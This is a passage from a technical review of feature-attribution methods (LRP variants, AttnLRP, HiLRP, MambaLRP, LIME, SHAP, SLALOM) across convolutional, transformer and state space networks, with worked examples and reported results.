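In a ReLU network without biases, this plain rule equals gradient times input. If a neuron's relevance is its summed input times its gradient, the sum cancels the rule's denominator, and each input's relevance is its activation times its gradient. A program can therefore compute LRP in one backward pass, changing the gradient only at layers that need a special rule. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for forecasting transformers, modifying the gradients at the attention and normalization layers.

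The plain rule gives noisy heatmaps on images, so users often favour positive contributions. The γ-rule increases each positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ, and the z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions altogether. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 4:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| γ-rule with γ = 0.25 | 5.45 | −1.45 | 4 |
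| z⁺ rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |

All three conserve relevance, so conservation is no basis for choosing between them, but the choice has large effects. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged photographs of different classes in 2×2 grids and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph of that class. LRP's results were highly sensitive to γ. LRP with the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers did better than every other method they tried, though they note that the measure counts only positive scores, which the z⁺ rule favours.

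### Batch normalization and skip connections

Even ordinary convolutional networks contain layers that LRP can handle in more than one way. One example is batch normalization, which rescales each feature map and adds a constant. The scale and constant are fixed after training, so a user can merge them into the neighbouring convolution or keep them as a separate layer. The network's output is the same either way, but the LRP scores may differ.

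Suppose a filter adds contributions of 6 and −2 to get 4, and batch normalization multiplies this by −1 and adds 5, giving 1. If the normalization is treated as a separate layer, its contributions are −4 from the filter and 5 from the constant. Under a z⁺ rule that gives constants a share, the constant then receives all the relevance and the filter's inputs receive none. If the normalization is merged into the filter, the contributions are −6, 2 and the constant 5, so the second input receives 2/7 of the relevance.

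Rao and colleagues, who merged the layers, describe a more serious consequence of LRP's sensitivity to how a network is written down. In one experiment, they gave each photograph in the grid its own classifier, so the other three could not affect its score. LRP correctly gave those three no relevance, but they note that someone could construct an equivalent network in which relevance reaches those photographs.

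Batch normalization also moves evidence into the constants. Rao and colleagues found that blurring gradient-times-input heatmaps greatly improved localization on VGG19, but not on a version with batch normalization. They attribute this to batch normalization centring the activations around zero, which makes the sign of a contribution a poor indicator of whether it supports the class, and the constants hold that information instead.

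A skip connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x), giving y = x + F(x). Sharing relevance in proportion to these two parts works badly when they nearly cancel. If x is 5 and F(x) is −4, a relevance of 1 is split into 5 and −4. These still sum to 1, but both are much larger in size than the output they explain. Dividing by absolute size instead gives 5/9 and 4/9, which also sum to 1 but don't show that the block lowered the result. Researchers were still working on the question when *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) proposed a version of LRP for ResNet, the best-known family of networks with skip connections.

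### What breaks in a transformer

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found in *XAI for Transformers* that layer normalization and attention in transformers can severely impair conservation in existing attribution methods.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their spread. Unlike batch normalization after training, it computes both from the current input. Doubling every number in the token doubles the mean and the spread too, so the result stays the same. Let g(x) be the class score as a function of the token x that enters the normalization. Ignoring the small stabilizing constant in the denominator,

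g(cx) = g(x) for every c > 0, and differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ = 0

The left side is the sum of gradient times input, so the scores always cancel out, whatever the class score is.

For example, a simpler normalization divides a pair (x₁, x₂) by its length, √(x₁² + x₂²), and outputs the first number of the result. At (3, 4) the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The gradients are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient times input gives attributions of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. If the length is treated as a constant 5, the attributions are 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output. However, x₂ then gets no attribution, even though raising it lowers the output.

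Many vision transformers apply a final normalization layer before the classifier, with no skip connection around it. If a program uses the ordinary gradient to pass relevance back through this layer, the relevance sums to zero, and conservation rules in the earlier layers keep the total at zero down to the pixels.

Attention raises a different problem, because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. A token's *value* is a list of numbers that a linear layer computes from it. For each token, attention outputs a weighted sum of the values of the tokens it can attend to. To get the weights, the model multiplies the token's *query* by the *key* of each of those tokens. The softmax function then turns these products into positive weights that sum to 1.

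Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, adding 2 to the output. Gradient times input gives 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, twice the relevance that arrived. To conserve relevance, a method can split it equally, 1 and 1, or treat the weight as a constant and give the full 2 to the value. Giving everything to the value shows what each token passed on, given where the model attended. The equal split also gives credit to the tokens that determined where it attended.

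### Are attention weights an explanation in themselves?

Attention weights already look like attributions, since they are positive and sum to 1, and many researchers have read them that way. A single layer's weights are hard to interpret in a deep network because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, therefore combines the layers by multiplying their attention matrices:

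Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ · Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

Attention rollout starts from the identity matrix, in which each token depends only on itself. Suppose that in the first layer token 1 divides its attention equally between itself and token 2, while token 2 attends only to itself. In the second layer, token 1 gives a weight of 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to token 2. Rollout then assigns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of token 1's second-layer output to input token 1 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 to input token 2.

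Those numbers would be the same even if token 2's value were zero and the token passed on nothing. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes rollout for leaving out the values and the MLPs. It also cites evidence that transformers can perform surprisingly well when fixed patterns replace the learned attention, which suggests that much of a model's predictive power comes from outside those learned patterns. Rollout also can't show evidence against a class, because its scores are never negative, and it gives the same heatmap for every class, because the attention matrices don't depend on which output the user wants to explain.

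In 2019, Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as faithful explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by clarifying when the weights can be informative. The weights describe how tokens are connected, but they are an incomplete attribution of the output.

### Conservative propagation and AttnLRP

Researchers first used LRP in transformers to score whole attention heads, so *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass before it reached the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations that continued to the input applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLPs.

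Ali and colleagues proposed a remedy now known as conservative propagation, or CP-LRP. It treats the attention weights and the mean and spread in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass only, so the model's prediction doesn't change. Attention is then a sum of values with fixed weights, so the ordinary rule for linear layers applies, and queries and keys get no relevance.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also assigns relevance to queries and keys. It divides the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. The weight's half then goes back through the softmax to the product of query and key, where AttnLRP divides it equally between the two. For layer normalization, AttnLRP uses an identity rule, so the relevance passes through unchanged.

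The softmax step is the most doubtful one. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by a straight line around the current input (a first-order Taylor expansion), which leads to the rule

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₖ R(Aₖ))

where zᵢ is the number that enters the softmax for token i and Aᵢ is the resulting attention weight. Suppose two tokens have z values of 2 and 0, so their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and all the relevance, 1 in total, is on the first weight. The rule gives the first token 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second token 0. The other 0.76 belongs to the constant term of the approximation and never reaches a token. You and colleagues describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, which is true of this step only if that constant is included in the total.

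Both methods also leave open how to handle token position. A transformer needs information about the order of its tokens, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers needs attribution to this positional information, which it has lacked.

### A comparison with leaving tokens out

You and colleagues compared both methods with leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to one token or pixel at a time. They first proved that AttnLRP's equal split lacks implementation invariance. Their example is the product x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute it as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃):

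| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split on (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split on x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out on either | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first grouping, x₃ gets half of the 24, and x₁ and x₂ share the other half. In the second, x₁ gets the larger share. Leave-one-out gives the same scores for both because it uses only the output. But its scores sum to 72, so no method that conserves relevance could match them exactly.

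Conservative propagation would avoid this inconsistency. If x₃ is treated as the value, it receives the full relevance of 24 under both groupings, but only because the rule assigns none to the other two factors.

To test the effect on real data, You and colleagues trained a small attention network without a softmax on images of handwritten digits. Without the softmax, a program can start by multiplying either the queries and keys or the keys and values. The two versions had the same weights and computed the same function, but AttnLRP's scores for them had a correlation of only 0.79. The correlation between AttnLRP's scores and leave-one-out was about 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, yet its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance alone does not bring a method closer to leave-one-out.

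Ordinary attention uses a softmax between the two multiplications, so a program can't regroup them. The proof therefore applies most directly to networks with linear attention, where engineers choose the order of multiplication for speed.

A second experiment used BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, on two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB. You et al. measured each method's correlation with leave-one-out. They also ran two deletion tests, one removing the highest-scored tokens first and the other removing the lowest-scored first. A large gap between the two results means the scores separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

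| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, conservative propagation agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did. On IMDB the difference was negligible, perhaps because longer reviews contain more words that repeat the same evidence. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's weaker agreement to its softmax rule. When they replaced the rule in one layer at a time, agreement improved most for middle and later layers, where attention is often spread almost evenly. In such layers, the rule's linear approximation can miss the large effect of removing a token.

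The deletion gaps make leave-one-out a questionable standard. On IMDB, both forms of LRP had about twice the gap of leave-one-out, and on SST all three were close. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", removing only one of the words may barely change the model's prediction, so leave-one-out gives both a low score. Removing both may change the prediction a lot, which a deletion test would detect. Agreement with leave-one-out shows that a method predicts the effect of single removals, but not that it ranks groups of words well. You et al. also acknowledge that they tested only BERT and one very simple attention network.

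### Four building blocks for newer vision transformers

Many recent vision transformers modify the original attention mechanism. Swin restricts it to small windows and merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a simpler product. AttnLRP has no published rules for such operations, and a program that lacks a rule for an operation uses the ordinary gradient instead.

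Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, argue that these networks combine the same few operations in different orders. They define four building blocks, each with one rule:

| Building block | Examples | Where the relevance goes | What the rule holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Layers that compute queries, keys and values | To each input by its contribution, with extra weight on positive ones | Nothing that depends on the input |
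| Bilinear mixing | Attention weight times value | To one factor, such as the value | The other factor |
| Normalization or gating | Softmax, layer normalization | To the number being rescaled | The denominator or gate |
| Reindexing | Cutting the image into windows, shifting them, joining lists | Back to the original position | Nothing |

Patch merging in Swin is an example of how the blocks combine. It joins the lists of numbers from four neighbouring tokens into one list, which is reindexing, and then applies a linear map, so its rule is the ordinary linear rule with four times as many inputs. If every block conserves relevance, so does any sequence of them, and a user who wants to explain a new network only has to label each operation with its type. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes a related approach called DynamicLRP, which passes relevance back through the record of basic operations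 that software keeps for computing gradients.

HiLRP by default treats the attention weights as fixed, as conservative propagation does, so relevance passes only through the values. In a test of the rules, this kept 82% of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29%. Nishankar and colleagues chose the default even though the softmax rule gave better localization on a standard vision transformer, where its conservation error was more than twice as large.

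They also measured what happens when a user extends AttnLRP to newer networks without adding rules. On Swin, the pixel scores summed to 3.08 times the class score. On the other four networks they summed to zero, as expected from the derivation for layer normalization. These errors were not visible in the heatmaps, and in the networks with a zero sum, the highest point still fell on the object in 80% to 93% of the images. One cause is that a software library may define several versions of layer normalization, and a correction that misses one produces no error message. HiLRP therefore includes a check that stops the program if any normalization runs without its rule.

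HiLRP's pixel scores summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the class score, depending on the network. That is much better than a sum of zero, but readers still can't take a pixel score of 0.1 to mean 0.1 units of output. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only for tokens, because the total relevance changes in the first layers, which turn pixels into tokens. They also report that γ, which should affect only the look of the heatmap, changed the total on one version of EfficientViT.

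MobileViT-v2 doesn't fit the scheme because it normalizes over the entire image, which makes every position depend on every other. Treating the image-wide mean as a constant made localization worse without improving conservation. State space models don't fit either, and Nishankar and colleagues expect them to need a fifth rule.

### State space models

At step t, a state space model such as Mamba computes

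hₜ = Āₜ · hₜ₋₁ + τₜ · Bₜ · uₜ and yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ + D · uₜ

where hₜ is the hidden state, uₜ is the current input and yₜ is the output. Āₜ controls how much of the old state remains, τₜ and Bₜ control how much of the input enters, and Cₜ controls how the model reads the state. D is a fixed weight that lets the input bypass the state. Mamba computes τₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the input itself, and Āₜ depends on τₜ. The term τₜBₜuₜ is therefore a product of three quantities that all depend on the input, and the old state passes through another such product at every step.

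MambaLRP (Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) treats the three control quantities and the denominators of normalization layers as constants. The output is then a weighted sum of the inputs, so the ordinary linear rule applies. Suppose the inputs are 4 and 2, each enters the state unchanged, and the model keeps half of the old state at the second step. The state is 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, so each input gets a relevance of 2. But the second input may also have caused the model to discard half of the first, and MambaLRP doesn't count that effect in the second input's relevance.

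A related method uses the same sum to describe Mamba as a form of attention. The weight of an early input in a later output is the product of how much of the input entered the state, how much of it remained and how strongly the output draws on it. These weights form a grid, with one weight for each pair of steps, much like an attention matrix.

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, let the control quantities receive relevance too. They tested their method on VMamba, which reads an image as four sequences in different directions. In a preprint that has not yet had peer review, they extend DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between the output for an input and the output for a baseline. For a product ab, let a⁰ and b⁰ be the baseline values and Δa and Δb the changes from them. The shares are

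R(a) = b⁰Δa + ½ΔaΔb and R(b) = a⁰Δb + ½ΔaΔb

This formula also produces both ways of dividing 0.5 × 4 between the attention weight and the value. If the baseline is zero for both, each gets 1. If the baseline keeps the weight at 0.5 and sets only the value to zero, the value gets the full 2. Holding the attention weights fixed is therefore the same as choosing a baseline with the same attention weights as the input.

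For a product of three factors, Kakati and Puhan divide each interaction equally among the factors involved. With a zero baseline, the product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24, and each factor receives 8. This is also the average of the results from the three possible groupings, so each factor's share no longer depends on which grouping the program uses. The method removes this dependence only for the one three-factor product in Mamba, and the explanation as a whole still depends on the network's wiring.

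On 1,000 held-out photographs, MambaLIFT had a larger deletion gap than MambaLRP, 4.16 against 3.88 on the smaller VMamba and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger one. Random scores had a gap of about 0.01. Kakati and Puhan measured these gaps by replacing pixels with the average colour. When they used blurred pixels instead, MambaLIFT's advantage nearly disappeared. On the smaller model, MambaLIFT took 8.7 seconds per image when it processed its four baselines one after another, while MambaLRP took 0.06 seconds.

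### Does conservation make an attribution faithful?

Like completeness, conservation gives each score a unit. But it constrains only the total, so a method that gave each of 100 features one hundredth of the output, regardless of how the network works, would satisfy it.

Kakati and Puhan found that different ways of propagating relevance can all conserve it exactly and still produce different heatmaps. Under one alternative way of carrying relevance back through MambaLIFT's hidden state, the rank correlation with the original heatmaps fell to 0.54. Changing the baseline from the average colour to black reduced the correlation to 0.11. The γ-rule also mattered more than the choice between MambaLRP and MambaLIFT. On the images used for tuning, raising γ from 0 to 0.25 increased MambaLRP's deletion gap from 1.89 to 3.85, while MambaLIFT's best setting reached 4.10.

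They also tested whether relevance predicts the effect of disabling part of the network. In each block, they reset one mechanism to its baseline value and measured the drop in the class score. The rank correlation between this drop and the mechanism's relevance was 0.24 for the whole state space branch and −0.11 for its memory of earlier steps. In a related test on 250 images, the memory had 30% of the relevance, but disabling it throughout the network raised the class score by 29% of the difference from the baseline. Resetting a mechanism can put the network into an unfamiliar state, so this test is imperfect too. Relevance and measured effects agreed closely when the changes were very small and γ was zero.

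This doubt has theoretical support. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that an attribution method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes, even if the method is complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. The theorem concerns methods such as integrated gradients and proves only that they can fail, so it doesn't show that LRP fails on any particular network.

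A method can also do well without conserving relevance. Nishankar and colleagues compared heatmaps with estimated Shapley values for regions of an image. On Swin, HiLRP had a rank correlation of 0.53 and Grad-CAM, which does not conserve relevance, had 0.52. On EfficientViT the correlations were 0.42 and 0.08, but the researchers attribute Grad-CAM's failure there to the lack of a suitable feature map. Arora and colleagues trained a method to rank the internal parts of language models by how much the output depends on them. Its scores have no fixed total, yet it outperformed AttnLRP and the other methods they tested. It had an advantage, because it was trained on a loss closely related to the one used in the test.

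Conservation is more useful for finding errors in a program, since a sum of zero or three times the class score shows that something is wrong even if the heatmap looks convincing. But it doesn't catch every error. Kakati and Puhan deliberately put four faults in their program, including a wrong slope for an activation function wherever its input equalled the baseline. With that fault, the relevance scores still summed to the correct total, and the error appeared only when they compared the results with ordinary gradients for very small changes.

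## Do methods that treat the network as a black box avoid the problem?

LIME, SHAP and occlusion need no rules for layers, because they only change the input and record the output. The same is true of RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for images in 2018. It applies thousands of random masks to the image, one at a time, and gives each pixel the average class score over the masks that left it visible.

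Black-box methods run on any network, but their scores may not be equally meaningful on every network. The architecture still affects how well separate scores for each input feature can describe the network's behaviour, and how its output changes when part of the input is missing.

### Can a transformer behave like a sum?

LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs, and people often read SHAP scores as if they were weights in such a model. If a word has a score of 2, removing it should lower the output by about 2. This reading treats the network as an additive model, in which the output is a constant plus the sum of the tokens' weights. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that simple transformers cannot compute such a sum.

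Their argument starts from the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Take one attention layer without position information, and suppose the word "perfect" has a value of 2.5:

| Input | Attention weights | Output of attention | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | ½, ½ | 2.5 | 5 |
| perfect perfect perfect | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The rest of the network receives the same numbers in all three cases, so it must give the same output. Adding attention heads or layers doesn't change this, because every token still looks the same in each layer. The proof also covers additive models in which a token's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are models with a constant output and models that depend only on the first token.

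The proof leaves out position information and treats the class token as an ordinary token, and both simplifications matter. Suppose a separate class token has a value of 0 and attention is even. An input with one "perfect" then averages to ½ × 2.5 = 1.25 and an input with two averages to ⅔ × 2.5 = 1.67, so a later layer could in principle compute the number of copies. It could also get the length from position information. Leemann and colleagues reply that no network of realistic size could undo the averaging for every input, since the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. This argument is not a proof and may overstate the difficulty, because when attention is even, multiplying the average by the number of tokens recovers the sum for every sequence.

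Their experiments are more convincing on this point because they used unmodified models. A four-layer BERT output 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". An additive model with separate weights for each position can match all four numbers if a second "perfect" adds 0 and a second "worst" adds 0.1. It then predicts −2.6 + 0 = −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT's output was 0.0, about the average of its outputs for the two words.

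Leemann and colleagues also generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", so that the correct output was the sum of the words' weights. Fully connected networks learned this sum approximately. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output however many copies of "perfect" the input contained. SHAP therefore gave each copy too high a score in short inputs and too low a score in long ones, because it divided a nearly fixed total among the copies. However, the training texts had 15 words on average, and only one word in twenty was "perfect". Inputs that repeat one word are unlike these texts, so the test exaggerates how badly the networks do on ordinary text.

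### Two scores for each token

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), which imitates a single attention layer. Each token t gets a value score v(t), which is the output it would produce alone, and an importance score s(t), which determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

F = Σᵢ αᵢ · v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

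Suppose "perfect" has a value score of 2.5, "the" has 0.5, and their importance scores give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output for "the perfect" is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1. Removing "the" raises the output to 2.5, even though "the" has a positive value score, because "perfect" then gets all the weight. An additive score of −0.4 for "the" would describe the removal correctly but would not show that "the" alone gives a positive output.

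For users who want one number per token, Leemann and colleagues multiply v by exp(s), but the result can have the wrong sign. They derive αᵢ(vᵢ − F) as the effect of slightly strengthening a token. For "the", this effect is 0.2 × (0.5 − 2.1) = −0.32, while v · exp(s) is positive.

They fit SLALOM in two ways. SLALOM-eff queries the network with random pairs of tokens from the text, which is fast, and SLALOM-fidel uses copies of the text with up to five tokens removed. To test how well the scores predict the network's behaviour, they removed up to ten random tokens from film and restaurant reviews. SLALOM-fidel predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the closest competitor, a form of LRP. Part of this gain may come from fitting SLALOM to small removals like those in the test, whereas standard LIME also removes large parts of a text.

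SLALOM has no such lead when the task is only to rank the tokens. In deletion tests, where higher numbers are better, the averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 were:

| Method | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 |

These results support the common defence that additive scores only have to describe the network near one input. A sum can approximate a weighted average well if the text is long and the user removes little of it. Suppose 100 tokens have equal weight, ten of them have a value score of 5 and the rest have 0, so the output is 0.5. Removing one of the ten lowers the output by about 0.05, and removing five lowers it by about 0.24, close to five times as much. If the text is just "perfect perfect", removing either token changes nothing,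 and the approximation is useless.

The defence therefore holds for ranking the words of a long text. It is weaker for short inputs and large removals, and for anyone who wants to read a score as the amount a feature contributes to the output. It fails for a scientist who trains a transformer and hopes the explanation will reveal the rule behind the data. If the rule is a sum, the transformer may learn something else, and an accurate explanation will describe what it learned. Additive scores can be inexact on other architectures too. A fully connected network can learn a sum, but it can also learn a product, which no list of single scores describes.

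SLALOM also gives up some of the generality of a black-box method, because the user needs to know that the network relies on attention. Leemann and colleagues recommend it only for such models. On Mamba, its importance scores were slightly worse than chance at picking out the words that people had marked as relevant (0.44 against 0.5). However, on a fully connected network without attention, it did better than both LIME and SHAP in deletion tests. Good results in those tests are therefore weak evidence that an explanation has the right form for the architecture.

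### What does the network do with a gap?

Every method in this group has to remove features, and how it can do this depends on the network. A user can delete a word from a sentence and give the model the shorter sentence. The filters in a convolutional network need a number at every position in an image, so the user has to fill the removed area with black, grey, noise or a blur. With a vision transformer, the user can instead drop some of the tokens after the network has cut the image into patches and added position information, and attention then divides its weights among the remaining tokens.

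Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared the two approaches on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They blacked out 16×16-pixel patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the matching tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. As they blacked out more patches, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares, which looks somewhat like a crossword. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were covered first, and were largely unrelated to the image's content once a quarter of it was covered. ViT-S's predictions mostly stayed the same or moved to a related class.

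The effect also appears with LIME. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, using 1,000 masked copies of each image. The top-scored patches for different colours agreed little more than random choices would. ViT-S was perfectly consistent in this test because dropping tokens leaves no fill colour to vary, so its consistency is not evidence of better explanations.

A deletion test is more informative. For each network, Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME had scored highest, then repeated the test using LIME scores from a second copy with different starting weights, scores from the other architecture, and random scores. On ViT-S, removing patches according to the network's own scores changed its answers fastest, and removing them at random had little effect. On ResNet-50, all four sets of scores changed the answers at about the same rate. The LIME scores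 for ResNet-50 may still have had some value, because the deletion test also blacks out patches, which may have disrupted the network too much for the test to distinguish good scores from bad ones.

These experiments change the architecture and the removal method at the same time. To separate the two factors, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. ViT-S was still much less affected than ResNet-50, but dropping tokens worked better than blacking out pixels, so both factors contribute. In a similar comparison in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), removing half of the image reduced accuracy to 0.1% for ResNet-50 and 70% for DeiT-S, another small vision transformer.

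Convolution alone does not explain this sensitivity to masking. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) includes ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows design and training choices from transformers. Under heavy random masking, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 97% to 1%, while that of the smallest ConvNeXt fell from 97% to 58%. The smallest vision transformer did only slightly better, falling from 92% to 61%. Training seems to explain part of the difference. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, it became much more stable, and its own LIME scores did best in the deletion test. However, retraining produces a different network, so the explanations describe that network rather than the original.

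A remedy that takes less computation is to correct the network's outputs without changing the network. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that a simple linear correction of the class scores reduced the bias in its experiments. It also warns that the correction may not be enough for every type of model, and that nobody yet knows how the bias varies with architecture and data.

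Dropping a token is not neutral either, because the network has to work with fewer tokens than in training and every remaining token gets more weight. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that dropping tokens causes no bias, but supports this only with example images. Jain and colleagues write in one place that dropping tokens eliminates the bias and in others that it substantially reduces it. In recordings, the removed part is usually replaced with zeros. A convolutional network may detect the sudden edges this creates, and in Mamba the zeros can also change how much of the earlier input the hidden state keeps. A low score after such a test can therefore reflect the gap as well as the missing evidence.

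### An impossibility result

Some questions would remain unanswerable even with a perfect way of removing features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

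Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. If the baseline consists of many inputs, completeness refers to the model's average output on them. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Occlusion, LIME and RISE are not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

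An example with one feature shows how the proof works. The input is x = 0 and the baseline is x = 1. Model A rises with slope 1 until x = 0.2, then falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 1. Model B is f(x) = −x. Both models output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from the input raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Because of linearity, the same construction works when the model has many other features.

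No rule based on the score can tell A from B. If a rule is guaranteed to recognize falling models at least 80% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognize rising models more than 20% of the time. A user who ignores the model and guesses "falling" at random 80% of the time does equally well.

The theorem needs three conditions:

- The feature can take many values around the input. Words that are only present or absent fall outside it.
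- At least part of the baseline lies outside the small region that the user is asking about, as a black image normally does.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to bend outside that region. Ordinary ReLU networks are, and linear models are not.

These conditions don't depend on convolution or attention, so switching to another architecture of similar flexibility doesn't avoid the problem. But the result concerns guarantees over all possible models, and a trained network may behave more simply than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. On tables of numbers, the plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better.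 On images, every method was close to guessing, though most people want a heatmap to explain something other than the effect of a small change to one pixel.

Other questions can still be answered. The plain gradient, where it exists, correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. Occlusion directly measures how the output changes when one feature takes its baseline value. A user can also answer any question about the network's behaviour near the input by querying it at enough nearby points.

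Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. By that standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, so the limits they find also depend on what the user already knows about the model.

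### How many calls does an explanation take?

Black-box methods pay for their generality in calls to the model. The number depends on how many combinations of features the user wants to remove:

| Features | Each feature alone | Also every pair | Every subset (exact Shapley values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |
| 200, such as the words of a review | 201 | 20,101 | about 10⁶⁰ |
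| 50,176, the pixels of a 224×224 image | 50,177 | about 1.3 billion | about 10¹⁵¹⁰⁴ |

Each count includes one call for the unchanged input. LIME and practical versions of SHAP make only a sample of the calls counted in the last column, so the user chooses how many to make and accepts some error. Without further assumptions, determining the 200 weights and the constant of a linear model takes at least 201 calls with different inputs, and more if the outputs aren't exactly linear. For images, users therefore score patches instead of pixels. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 calls for LIME, which is about five times the number of patches (196) but would be far too few for 50,176 pixels.

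In theory, SLALOM needs only 2n − 1 calls to the model for n different tokens, one for each token alone and the rest for pairs. Using so few is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues normally used 5,000. They found that 500 were enough to match SHAP in a deletion test on reviews of about 200 tokens.

The running time depends on the length of the input as well as the number of calls, because a call with two tokens is much faster than one with the full text. With 5,000 calls each on a small BERT-type model, SHAP took 11.6 seconds per explanation, LIME 3.9 and SLALOM-eff 2.0. Integrated gradients and LRP took 0.02 seconds. With 1,000 calls each on BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion parameters, SHAP took 25 seconds, LIME 16 and SLALOM-eff 0.6.

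The guaranteed answers that Bilodeau and colleagues describe take even more queries. They assume a model whose output can't change faster than its input, and ask whether moving some features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting such an effect for one feature. For ten features, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to get a chance above 90%, and at the same rate of growth, 20 features would take about 200 million.

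## Does a method that works on one architecture work on another?

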